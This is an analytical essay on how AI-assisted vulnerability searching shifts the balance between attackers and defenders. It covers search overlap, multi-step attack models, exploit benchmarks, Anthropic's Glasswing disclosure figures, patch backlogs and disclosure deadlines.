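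The people with AI averaged 15.3 findings each, compared with 5.6 for those without it. The group with AI made 104 different findings and the group without it made 62, with 46 common to both. If the group with AI had been defending and the other group attacking, the defenders would have found 74% of what the attackers found. The 16 findings made only by people without AI included ten of high severity and one critical. Someone working without AI also had the highest individual score.

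The routes into the network show how this can happen. Thirteen of the people with AI got from the outer part of the network to the internal systems, and 12 of them entered through the same finance application. Only three people without AI got inside, but two of them went through the network's gateway, which nobody with AI managed to use. One person told the AI to try the gateway, and when that failed, the AI moved on to the finance application. If the network's owner had used AI-assisted testers and repaired what they found, the owner would probably have secured the finance application but left the gateway open.

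The study covered only one network and used a modest model, and a stronger model might have found the gateway route. Chance also explains some of the 16 findings, since even two groups of twenty people with the same tools would not find exactly the same things. The study is still good evidence that people who use the same AI tend to converge on the same route, and that an attacker can benefit by doing something else.

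### Mixing models and methods

A defender can miss fewer flaws by using several different AI systems. Suppose one system has a 50% chance per run of finding flaw A and no chance of finding flaw B, and another has the opposite strengths. Ten runs of the first system will almost certainly find A but never B. Five runs of each have about a 97% chance of finding A and the same chance of finding B.

Mixing models also helped in *HoF-Bench*, but the gains were smaller. Four passes of the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one pass from each of the four best models found 68 on average. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, compared with $128 for the four passes of the best model.

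Mixing models helped much more in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study. GLM-5.3, the best single model, found only 60.4% of the 265 flaws in its two runs, but just 38 flaws were found by only one model. A defender who ran 23 of the 24 models would therefore leave an average of about 1.6 flaws (38 / 24) for an attacker who ran the remaining one, far fewer than the 39 that one run of GLM-5.3 missed and another found. Judging by the study's cost figures, all 48 runs together cost about $2,600, although the program was fairly small.

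Adding more models of the same generation eventually stops helping. In Yang and colleagues' study, three leading agents together found 238 flaws, and the other five added only four. Changing the harness helped more. Every agent had missed the remaining 23 flaws, but with a harness that Anthropic built for security work, Claude Opus 5.5 found six of the 22 it finished reviewing. Each review cost about ten times the typical amount, and each of the six successful reports contained between 14 and 32 findings for someone to read.

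Older tools and human testers can find flaws that AI models miss. Snyk's analyser caught path-traversal flaws that Claude kept missing, while Claude caught a likely database flaw that the analyser had missed. Both results come from Snyk, which sells the analyser, though the second counts against its own product. Human testers can add most by working without AI for part of the time, or at least by trying an attack route before asking the model where to look. If they start with the model's suggestions, they may end up testing the same target as everyone else, such as a finance application.

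An attacker can mix systems too. If both sides use the same mixture, the number of runs again matters most, and a defender can win by doing more of them. But a defender can include only the systems it has. An attacker who can choose will prefer one that the defender left out, such as a privately trained model or one released last week, and could do far better with it than the average of 1.6 flaws.

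## Why attacking and defending are different search problems

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender running the same model on the same code has to remove all of them. But the defender usually knows more about the system and can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws without searching for each one.

### One flaw against all of them

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrates the attacker's advantage. He imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs, help from allied governments and 10 million hours of testing a year.

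With a million bugs, testing finds one every 1,000 hours (a billion hours divided by a million). Paddy therefore finds one bug in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance he has missed Paddy's. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian would need 100 million hours for those results.) After ten years Paddy has ten bugs, and Brian has found about 9.5% of the million, so he probably knows about one of Paddy's ten. Brian would need three billion hours, or 300 years at his current rate, to have a 95% chance of finding Paddy's first bug.

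A defender who searches far more than the attacker is well protected against any single bug. The chance that Paddy finds a particular bug and Brian misses it is only about one in a million. But there are a million bugs, so Paddy can expect to find about one that Brian has missed.

Anderson allows that perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need 100,000 hours to find one he could use, which is still far less work than Brian's. With a hundred helpers, he could do it in a year.

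The example understates Brian's chances of finding the same bugs as Paddy because it assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. If they used the same AI model, both would tend to find the easy bugs first, so Brian would find far more than 1% of the bugs Paddy found.

### Attacks that need several steps

Paddy also wins as soon as he has one bug. Most real intrusions take several steps, and the defender can stop an intrusion by blocking just one step. Someone who takes over a gym member's account may still have to get into the internal network, gain administrator rights, find the payment records and copy them without anyone noticing.

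Suppose an attack takes five steps, and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the defender stops about 97% of attacks even though each step stops only half the attempts that reach it.

The attacker can usually choose between several routes, however. If there are r separate routes with k steps each, and each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one route works is

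1 − (1 − pᵏ)ʳ.

The attacker's chance of success rises from 3% with one five-step route to 47% with twenty. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this structure "OR-of-ANDs", because the attacker needs only one route, but every step on it has to work. Adding steps helps the defender more than adding routes helps the attacker. If each of the twenty routes had ten steps, the attacker's chance would drop to about 2%, and it would take around 650 such routes to bring it back to 47%.

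These figures depend heavily on the steps being independent. Suppose that one time in ten the attacker gets an administrator's password that works at every step. The chance of completing a single five-step route is then about 13% instead of 3%, and it stays above 10% however many steps the defender adds. Using the same software at every layer has a similar effect, because one flaw can let the attacker through all of them. So does searching every layer with the same AI model, because it may miss the same kind of flaw in each.

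Repeated attempts are just as damaging. If the attacker can try each step ten times without anyone noticing, and each try has an independent 50% chance, the attacker gets through all five steps 99.5% of the time. Several layers of defence therefore protect much better if a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

A long attack also gives the defender many chances to notice it. Attacking the main simulated network in AISI's tests takes 32 steps. If the defender had a 10% chance of noticing each step, the attacker would finish unnoticed only about 3% of the time. But noticing helps only if somebody reacts in time, and an AI agent may finish the attack before anyone reads the alert.

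An attacker who knows of a flaw in modern software often still has to get past other defences to use it. For instance, operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can write outside the program's memory still has to work out where to write. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents get past such defences. The agents were given 898 real flaws, each with a description and an input that triggered it, and asked to use the flaw to run code without permission. With the standard defences off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws within two hours each, and GPT-5.5 on 120. With the defences on, the agents succeeded on far fewer flaws, but still on some.

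The gap between identifying a flaw and exploiting it was also large in *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test on 100 real flaws in programs without source code. The agents had both the flawed and repaired versions of each program and had to work out the difference. The strongest agent identified the flaw in 88 cases but exploited it in only 20. With standard protections turned on, it could exploit only two of those 20.

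Defenders have an advantage because they can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. The size of that advantage depends on the model. In Wang and colleagues' test, Mythos Preview exploited only 12 of 193 Linux kernel flaws, but by November GPT-6 Cyber was writing exploits for hundreds.

Before language models could write exploits, some experts expected obstacles like these to give defenders the advantage. In *Security Technology Arms Race*, which looked mainly at chains of exploits for memory errors, Dowd (2021) argued that the advantage attackers had held for twenty years was shifting to defenders.

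### What the defender knows

The defender normally has the source code, settings and logs, and knows what the system is supposed to do. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the source code alone helps an AI find vulnerabilities.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 132 real flaws in business logic, the category that includes the gym's form. Each agent tried each flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents two hours per attempt on 13 Android apps. These agents always had the app itself, in a scrambled form that is hard to read, and sometimes had the source code too.

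| Measure | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: successful attempts | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Yang and colleagues: different flaws found | 41 | 58 |
| Zhang and colleagues: successful searches | 28.8% | 32.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues: different flaws found | 12 | 17 |

In both studies, the agents together found about 1.4 times as many different flaws with the source code as without it. The success rate rose less for the Android apps, perhaps because an agent can take an app apart and recover some of its workings, which it can't do with a website on someone else's server. The source code didn't always help. In the business-logic study, agents found 22 flaws only with the source code and five only without it, although chance probably explains some of this because each agent had only one attempt.

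Aikido's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* gives a much larger figure from the security industry. It reports that tests with access to the code found seven times as many high and critical flaws as tests without it, based on more than 1,000 of the company's AI tests. Aikido sells these tests, and customers who shared their code may have had different systems from those who didn't. The controlled studies are better evidence because they compare the same agents on the same software.

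Keeping source code secret is a fairly weak defence against AI search. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes SLYP, a system that searches for vulnerabilities in Windows components, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. On a test set of 20 components, SLYP found all 64 functions through which an attacker could reach a flaw. Two ordinary coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, found 61 and 49. SLYP also found 39 zero-days in Windows.

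Running a program can make its flaws much easier to find. In *SWE-Test* (2026), agents had to predict an input that would trigger a flaw in a real program. Feedback from running the program raised the average success rate of seven Claude Code set-ups from 19.3% to 36.4%. Attackers can get the same feedback on any program they can download. But if a service runs only on its owner's computers, attackers have to test their guesses on the live system, where failed attempts may show up in the logs.

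The defender's most useful knowledge may be the rules the software is supposed to follow. Yang and colleagues examined all 1,353 failed attempts in the business-logic study and found that the most common cause, at 35%, was failing to work out who should not be allowed to do what. In a program for sharing code, for example, a collaborator with read-only access was not supposed to see unpublished releases. GPT-5.4 found four genuine defects there but never identified the release as unpublished. The program's owner could have stated that rule in one sentence of the threat model, though the researchers didn't test how much this would help.

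Open-source software removes much of this advantage. The attacker can read and run the same code as the defender and look through its past changes and fixes. Many projects also develop in public, so outsiders can search new code before it is released. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects even publishes reports on which code it has covered, and attackers concentrate on the rest, as Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*.

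Both sides also benefit from what their models learned in training about well-known software. On 20 of the business-logic flaws, telling the agents which program they were searching raised their success rate from 21% to 41%. For a file server called Copyparty, successful attempts rose from two out of twelve to all twelve. If a program is private and used by only one gym, neither an attacker nor the gym has this help.

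Openness also has advantages for defenders. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to support the traditional view that public scrutiny helps people find and fix flaws, and suggests that AI could strengthen the case for openness by letting more people search. But its model leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw, and many open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. Organisations that use open-source software also still have some private knowledge, such as their settings, their logs and how their programs connect.

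### Knowing when the search has succeeded

An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works. Wang and colleagues tested agents by hiding a secret string, or flag, where an agent could read it only by running code without permission, so submitting the right string showed that the agent had broken in. They then used a second agent to check whether the exploit had used the intended flaw, but a real attacker would have no reason to care which flaw it used.

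A defender can use a flag in the same way to prove that a flaw exists, but not to prove that none remain. Zhang and colleagues wrote 495 automatic checks for the Android apps, each testing whether an attack has broken a particular security rule. If no check goes off, they conclude only that the attack broke none of the rules they had written. An unsuccessful search can also look much like a search of a system with no flaws. In one of the business-logic tests, GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 investigating password resets and two-factor login, and didn't find the flaw the researchers knew was there.

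False alarms make the defender's problem worse, because most code doesn't contain a vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) warns in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that a test for something rare has to be extremely accurate, or nearly all its positive results will be false. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 100 contain a flaw. If a model flags 95% of the flawed functions and 1% of the others, it reports 95 real flaws and 999 false ones, so fewer than one report in eleven is real.

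Dolan-Gavitt's solution is to plant flags and accept a report only if the agent brings one back, which ordinary code can check. This suits an attacker, because throwing away a real flaw does little harm as long as another one works. A strict filter can be dangerous for a defender. If a defender had repaired only the flaws that the agent in *CyberBinGym* could exploit, 68 of the 88 it identified would have stayed open to an attacker with more time or a better model.

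The defender therefore needs people to deal with reports that have no working exploit. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a language model can write a convincing but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. An attacker testing on a private copy mostly loses computing time to a false alarm, but on a live system, a failed exploit may also alert the defender.

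Even a working exploit can mislead a defender. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents searched about 25 web applications and reported more than 200 flaws, each with an exploit that worked on a copy the agents had set up. When people tested the exploits, they found that some worked only in a test environment. An attacker finds this out by trying the exploit on the real target. A defender could do the same, but may not want to risk breaking a system that customers are using.

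That risk matters most in places such as hospitals and power stations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to assure the tools' quality, a constraint attackers don't face. If a criminal's agent crashes one hospital's booking system, the criminal may move on to another hospital.

Knowing the rules can make checking easier. One of the apps Zhang and colleagues studied belongs to Home Assistant, a home-automation system that can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. Only the app itself should be able to report the phone's location, so one of their checks compares the recorded location before and after an attack. An agent found that any other app on the phone could send a false location. The check caught this, although nobody knew about the flaw when the researchers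 wrote the check. The researchers also ran general checks, such as one for crashes, on 80 successful attacks, and none went off. The specific checks took about 30 hours of work per app, but a developer could reuse them on every later report.

### When both sides search more

AI lets both attackers and defenders search more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked which side this kind of growth benefits. They argue that the budget an attacker needs, relative to the defender's, can change as both budgets grow. Earlier writers had often treated this ratio as fixed, for example at three to one.

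In their model, a system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. The attacker's zero-days are the ones the defender has missed, and their expected number is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender has missed. The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

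| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds is a zero-day, and more searching at this stage gives the attacker more of them. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further searching by both sides removes zero-days faster than the attacker finds new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps where an invader can concentrate, but because a border has a limited length, a large enough army can hold all of it.

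In this model, faster testing could eventually save Brian, even if Paddy speeds up by the same factor. If both tested 100 times as fast, Paddy would find about 100 bugs in a year, and Brian would have missed about 37 of them. If both tested 1,000 times as fast, Paddy would find about 1,000, but Brian would have found nearly all the bugs in the product, leaving less than a 5% chance that Paddy had found even one Brian missed.

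The first of Garfinkel and Dafoe's three simplifying assumptions is that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are uncorrelated. They accept that the two sides may find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools than when people search, which would help the defender. The overlap of 52% to 91% between two runs of the same model suggests that this effect can be large.

Second, they assume that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. They report that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern. This is right if the number of flaws is finite. But if each new discovery takes exponentially more effort, as Böhme and Falk found for fuzzing, the turning point may be a long way off.

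Their third assumption is that no new flaws appear during the search. This matters a great deal if AI also helps developers write more code. Suppose the number of flaws doubles every time both sides double their searching. Each side then keeps finding the same share of the flaws, so the attacker's supply of zero-days doubles too and never starts to fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect something similar in missile defence. Each interceptor can miss, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many get through. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which models a defender who invests first and an attacker who then decides how hard to search, also treats the difference between finite and growing attack surfaces as central. It focuses particularly on attacks against language models, which can depend on the wording of a prompt and the conversation before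 it.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although it still has to be repaired. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks and lets the number of attackers interested in each flaw grow until the defender repairs it. If attacker activity outgrows either discovery or patching, the expected total number of exploits has no upper limit. An organisation that searches well but patches slowly could therefore still lose to attackers.

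Another objection is that many defenders won't increase their effort at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, and argues that the favourable end of the curve assumes that defenders invest. The "defender" in the model is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, so a few rich companies can make up for others' inaction on a widely used program, but not on a neglected one that only a few small firms use.

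Chauvin makes a similar argument about the AI tools of 2026. He describes past searches as "sparse" sampling, in which attackers and defenders each looked at a small part of the code and rarely found the same flaws. He thinks AI is making the search dense, which should favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. His best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed.

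That would put defenders past the worst point on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but an attacker who searched equally hard could still expect to find three quarters as many zero-days as at the peak. The guess also looks too high for Linux, because Mythos Preview missed at least about half of the kernel flaws that GPT-6 Cyber later confirmed.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Defenders can avoid much of the search by making a type of flaw impossible. In the 2001 paper, Anderson mentions that if half of Windows's security bugs were memory errors of one kind, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove them all at once. An attacker would then need twice as long to find a bug. This method removes bugs whether or not either side has found them.

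Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust, do this for most memory errors. They check, before or while a program runs, that it stays within the memory set aside for it. If the code for FFmpeg's slice table had been written in such a language, the video with 65,536 slices would probably have crashed the program, and an attacker could not have used it to overwrite other data. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its engineers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They kept most of the old code and continued to fix bugs in it.

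This doesn't help with mistakes in business logic. The 132 flaws in Yang and colleagues' study came from programs in nine languages, including Rust, and the gym's form would have the same flaw in any of them. The gym's supplier could instead remove most flaws of this type by sending every request through a single piece of code that refuses access unless a rule allows it, so a programmer who adds a new form can't forget the check. A mistake in that code would affect every form, but there would be much less code to search.

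An organisation can do something similar with its network. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) distinguishes defences that make a route harder, such as a second login step, from those that remove it, such as disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online. In the earlier calculation, making a step harder reduces p on one route, while removing a connection can eliminate every route that uses it.

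The most thorough approach is to prove that the code has no flaws of certain kinds. Anderson suggested keeping the security-critical part of a system small enough that people could find all its bugs, but doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make application developers' work harder. The best-known example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that keeps programs separate and controls what each may access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what their specification allows. Overrunning memory would break that specification, so the proof rules out such errors throughout the code it covers. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program on some processors, and showed that the kernel enforces the access limits its users set.

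The proof assumes that the processor works as documented, and that the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code are correct. It applies only to certain versions and settings of the kernel. It doesn't rule out timing attacks, in which one program extracts another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. It also doesn't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel. If the gym's software ran on seL4, an attacker who took over the booking program couldn't reach the payment program through a kernel flaw of the kind the proof excludes. But any member could still change another member's address through the faulty form.

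The original proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. By 2026 language models could write long machine-checked proofs with little help, so those figures are no longer a good guide to how much work a similar project would take. A model can also repair the proof when a programmer changes the code, which used to require specialists. Models save much less work on the specification, which people still have to get right.

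## From finding a flaw to closing it

Until much more software comes with proofs, defenders have to repair most flaws one at a time. Premise 4 requires them to close each flaw before anyone exploits it, without opening new ones. In 2026, repairing flaws became the slowest part of the work, at least for open-source software.

### Who has to act

Suppose Anthropic's model finds a flaw in an open-source library that the gym's supplier has built into its product. The flaw starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability the model produces. Anthropic passes it to one of six outside security firms for triage, and the firm writes a report if the flaw is real. The library's maintainers, who may be volunteers, receive the report privately. If they agree with it, they write and test a patch and release a new version. The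 gym's supplier then has to notice the release, rebuild its product with the new library and send out the update. Finally, each of the three hundred gyms has to install it.

An attacker can use the flaw against a gym until the last step in closing it is complete, and Anthropic controls only the early steps. When maintainers ask for unreviewed reports, Anthropic skips the outside check, but the maintainers then have to check the reports themselves.

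A company that searches code it wrote and runs on its own servers can take every step itself.

### Glasswing's results in open-source software

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic and the outside firms had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, judging 1,587 to be real flaws and confirming 1,094 as high or critical. Maintainers had received reports of 530 high or critical flaws, some rated only by the model, and had patched 75.

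In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was glad that the model was finding flaws but thought it weird that developers had patched almost none of them. He saw "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without giving details.

Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches. First, many of its reports were recent, and its policy gave maintainers 90 days. Second, it was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Third, maintainers were already overloaded, and its reports were adding to the load.

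The later figures make these explanations easier to judge. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May totals for flaws of all severities, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
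| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported flaws rose only from 6% to 12%. The 90 days had run out by late August for everything in the May column. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch in November, unless many of the May reports were duplicates that Anthropic has since removed from its totals. How recent the reports were therefore explains less than it seemed to in May, and overload probably explains more.

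Anthropic has partly answered Schneier's complaint about details. Its public ledger contains a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered them. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether a flaw is real or serious.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a much harsher view of the November figures. It counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones between 8 September and 2 November, while findings rose by 11,813. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this count is lower than the 629 reported elsewhere. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number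 is the better guide to how many flaws are closed. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own products at the end of its article.

VulnCheck has a stronger case on quality. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but the firms had reviewed only 6,376 findings, or about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to judge the other nine. Those reports came from OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to maintainers without human review, so they don't contradict the 94.2%, but they suggest that the rate for unreviewed findings may be much lower.

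Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October because people couldn't validate findings fast enough, which Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes as the company's bottleneck. Projects must ask to join, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it does least for overloaded projects.

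### Companies that fix their own code

Repairs went much faster where companies owned the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its scanning product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week for the open-source flaws between May and November. Anthropic says the main reason is that these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

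Anthropic has also repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). *AI thinks different* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this number is representative of what AI is finding across the industry. Neither the 2,100 nor the 18,000 comes with a count of the flaws still open, so these figures are evidence that owners can repair many flaws, but not that they are keeping up.

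Microsoft had trouble keeping up even with the flaws in its own code. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to fix the flaws that the Mythos model had found. Microsoft's monthly security update covered a record 206 vulnerabilities in June and 622 in July. Customers then had to install those updates on their own machines, and owning the code does little to help Microsoft speed that up.

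Fixing other people's code doesn't have to be slow either. KIberblick runs a small AI search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick attributes this to the checks it does before reporting, which give every report evidence the maintainer can reproduce. It averages eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven or eight, so the number of reports from one sender can't explain the difference. But its 15 projects may be less busy than the ones others are also searching.

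### When findings arrive faster than repairs

Suppose the gym's supplier learns of 50 real flaws a week and can fix 20. The backlog of known, open flaws grows by 30 a week and reaches 300 after ten weeks. If the supplier's search found 100 real flaws a week instead, the backlog would reach 800 after ten weeks, and the supplier would still have fixed 200.

The extra findings don't make the software worse, because the flaws were already there, and they can help the supplier fix the worst ones first. If only five of each week's 50 flaws are serious, the programmers can fix those five immediately and spend the rest of the week on the others. This depends on reliable severity ratings. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. At Claude's rate, about 46 of the supplier's 50 flaws would be marked high or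 critical, and somebody would have to sort them again.

Checking reports also takes time away from fixing flaws. Say the programmers have 200 hours a week, and need two hours to check a report and eight to fix a real flaw. If every report is real, they can fix 20 flaws. If half the reports are false, each real flaw takes 12 hours, including all the checking, and they fix about 17. If nine in ten are false, each takes 28 hours and they fix seven.

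The backlog stops growing if the flaws run out. Suppose the product has 1,000 flaws and gains no new ones. The search finds them all in 20 weeks, but the repairs take 50. If attackers get an equally good model after six and a half months, or about 28 weeks, the supplier will still have 440 open flaws. Premise 4 therefore fails even with perfect coverage and perfect overlap. To finish in time, the supplier would have to fix about 36 flaws a week instead of 20, and a better search wouldn't speed up the repairs.

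The open-source figures follow a similar pattern. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers received about 149 reports a week from Anthropic and patched about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At about 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate is rough because some reports were only weeks old and some patches are missing from the count. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they haven't had the capacity to report.

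Anthropic says that a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet. In the supplier's case, a programmer who always took the newest report first could average a few days per repair while hundreds of older reports waited.

### Deadlines for publishing a flaw

People who report a flaw privately usually set a date for publishing it. The deadline pressures developers who might otherwise ignore the report. Users also eventually learn of the danger and can disconnect or shield the affected system. By convention, the finder waits 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the developer releases one sooner.

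Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that it set the old deadlines assuming that fixes would be made at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. It now sees more flaws being rediscovered as models improve, and thinks models can help write the fixes.

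Its argument about rediscovery is better supported than its argument about faster fixes, given the duplicate reports that maintainers see. The argument about faster fixes fits poorly with its own figures, in which most reported flaws still have no known patch. The gym's supplier has 300 flaws waiting and repairs 20 a week, so if it took them in order, it would reach a new report after 15 weeks, about two weeks past the old deadline and more than ten past the new one.

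Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension to the deadline for developers who are making progress. Flaws in critical infrastructure, or in a technical standard that many products follow, can take longer by agreement. Anthropic also commits to seeking agreement on a pace before it sends a project many reports. If attackers are already using a flaw, however, the deadline is seven days. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

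Anthropic had also let its 90-day deadline pass for some high and critical flaws, and still had not published them in November. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and will then start publishing the reports in January. This will be a hard test of the policy, because attackers will be able to read about any flaws that are still unpatched.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic made Glasswing's partners keep their findings inside the programme until May, but now lets them share findings and tools with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure standards. A partner that finds a flaw in a shared library can therefore warn other people who use it.

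### How a patch helps the attacker

Publishing a patch starts a race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, even if the developer never describes the flaw. The change itself can reveal it, as the added line in the gym's software does. An attacker can also test an attack on both versions of the program to confirm that it works on the old one and fails on the new one. The attacker then has to find systems that still run the old version.

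Language models are well suited to most of these steps. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* says that turning a patch into an exploit is the kind of mechanical analysis they excel at, and that they are very good at spotting known flaws in systems that haven't installed the patch. Attackers therefore need much less skill than before.

In open-source projects, the fix is often visible in the public code before the new version comes out, so attackers can study the patch before ordinary users can install it. If a project fixes a flaw quietly, without an advisory, users may see no reason to update quickly, and an attacker who reads every code change will still notice the fix.

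Anthropic's new policy is to wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, down from 45. The delay still protects users from attackers who rely on a written explanation, but less so from those who can give a model the code from before and after the patch.

Anthropic advises organisations that can't install every patch at once to start with the flaws in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It advises ranking the rest with EPSS, a daily estimate of how likely attackers are to use each flaw within the next 30 days.

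### Whether AI-found flaws are already public

Some maintainers wanted to stop keeping flaws secret. In April 2026, in the oss-security discussion of disclosure, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume that other people could trivially find any flaw found with a language model. If so, there would be little point in an embargo, the period in which developers keep a flaw private while they prepare a fix.

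Jacob Bachmeyer made the fullest case for this view. He argued that an embargo slows the repair because only a few people may work on it, in private. The delay is justified only if it keeps attackers from learning of the flaw. If two honest groups have found the flaw with public models, a criminal may have found it too, and wouldn't report it. A poster from a company called ROI AI replied that publishing reports puts developers under more time pressure and helps attackers. The objection is reasonable, though Bachmeyer suspected that the poster was a machine promoting a product.

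Whether to repair a flaw privately or publicly depends on how much secrecy delays the fix. Suppose a private repair takes 30 days and a public one takes ten, and that during the private repair there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker finds the flaw independently. On average, an attacker will then know about the flaw for about four days before it is fixed. A public repair gives every attacker ten days. If the daily chance is 3%, the private repair also gives an attacker about ten days on average, and the chance that one finds the flaw within the 30 days is 60%. This comparison favors public repair, because it treats one attacker knowing about the flaw as being as bad as every attacker knowing.

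So duplicate reports alone don't justify treating every AI-found flaw as public. Attackers would also have to be finding these flaws at a high rate, or the public process would have to be much faster than the private one. The case for public handling is stronger for minor flaws, where an exploit would do little harm and secrecy wastes maintainers' scarce time. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what its maintainers call an "avalanche" of reports.

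Bagnall, the Samba developer, countered that if models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, it becomes more important for everyone to patch at the same moment, which takes private coordination. He thought that much might depend on how people install the software. Some of his colleagues seem to spend all their time planning upgrades of OpenStack, which runs cloud services, while their own workstations update curl automatically. Publishing a fix is much less dangerous for curl on those workstations than for a system that takes months to upgrade.

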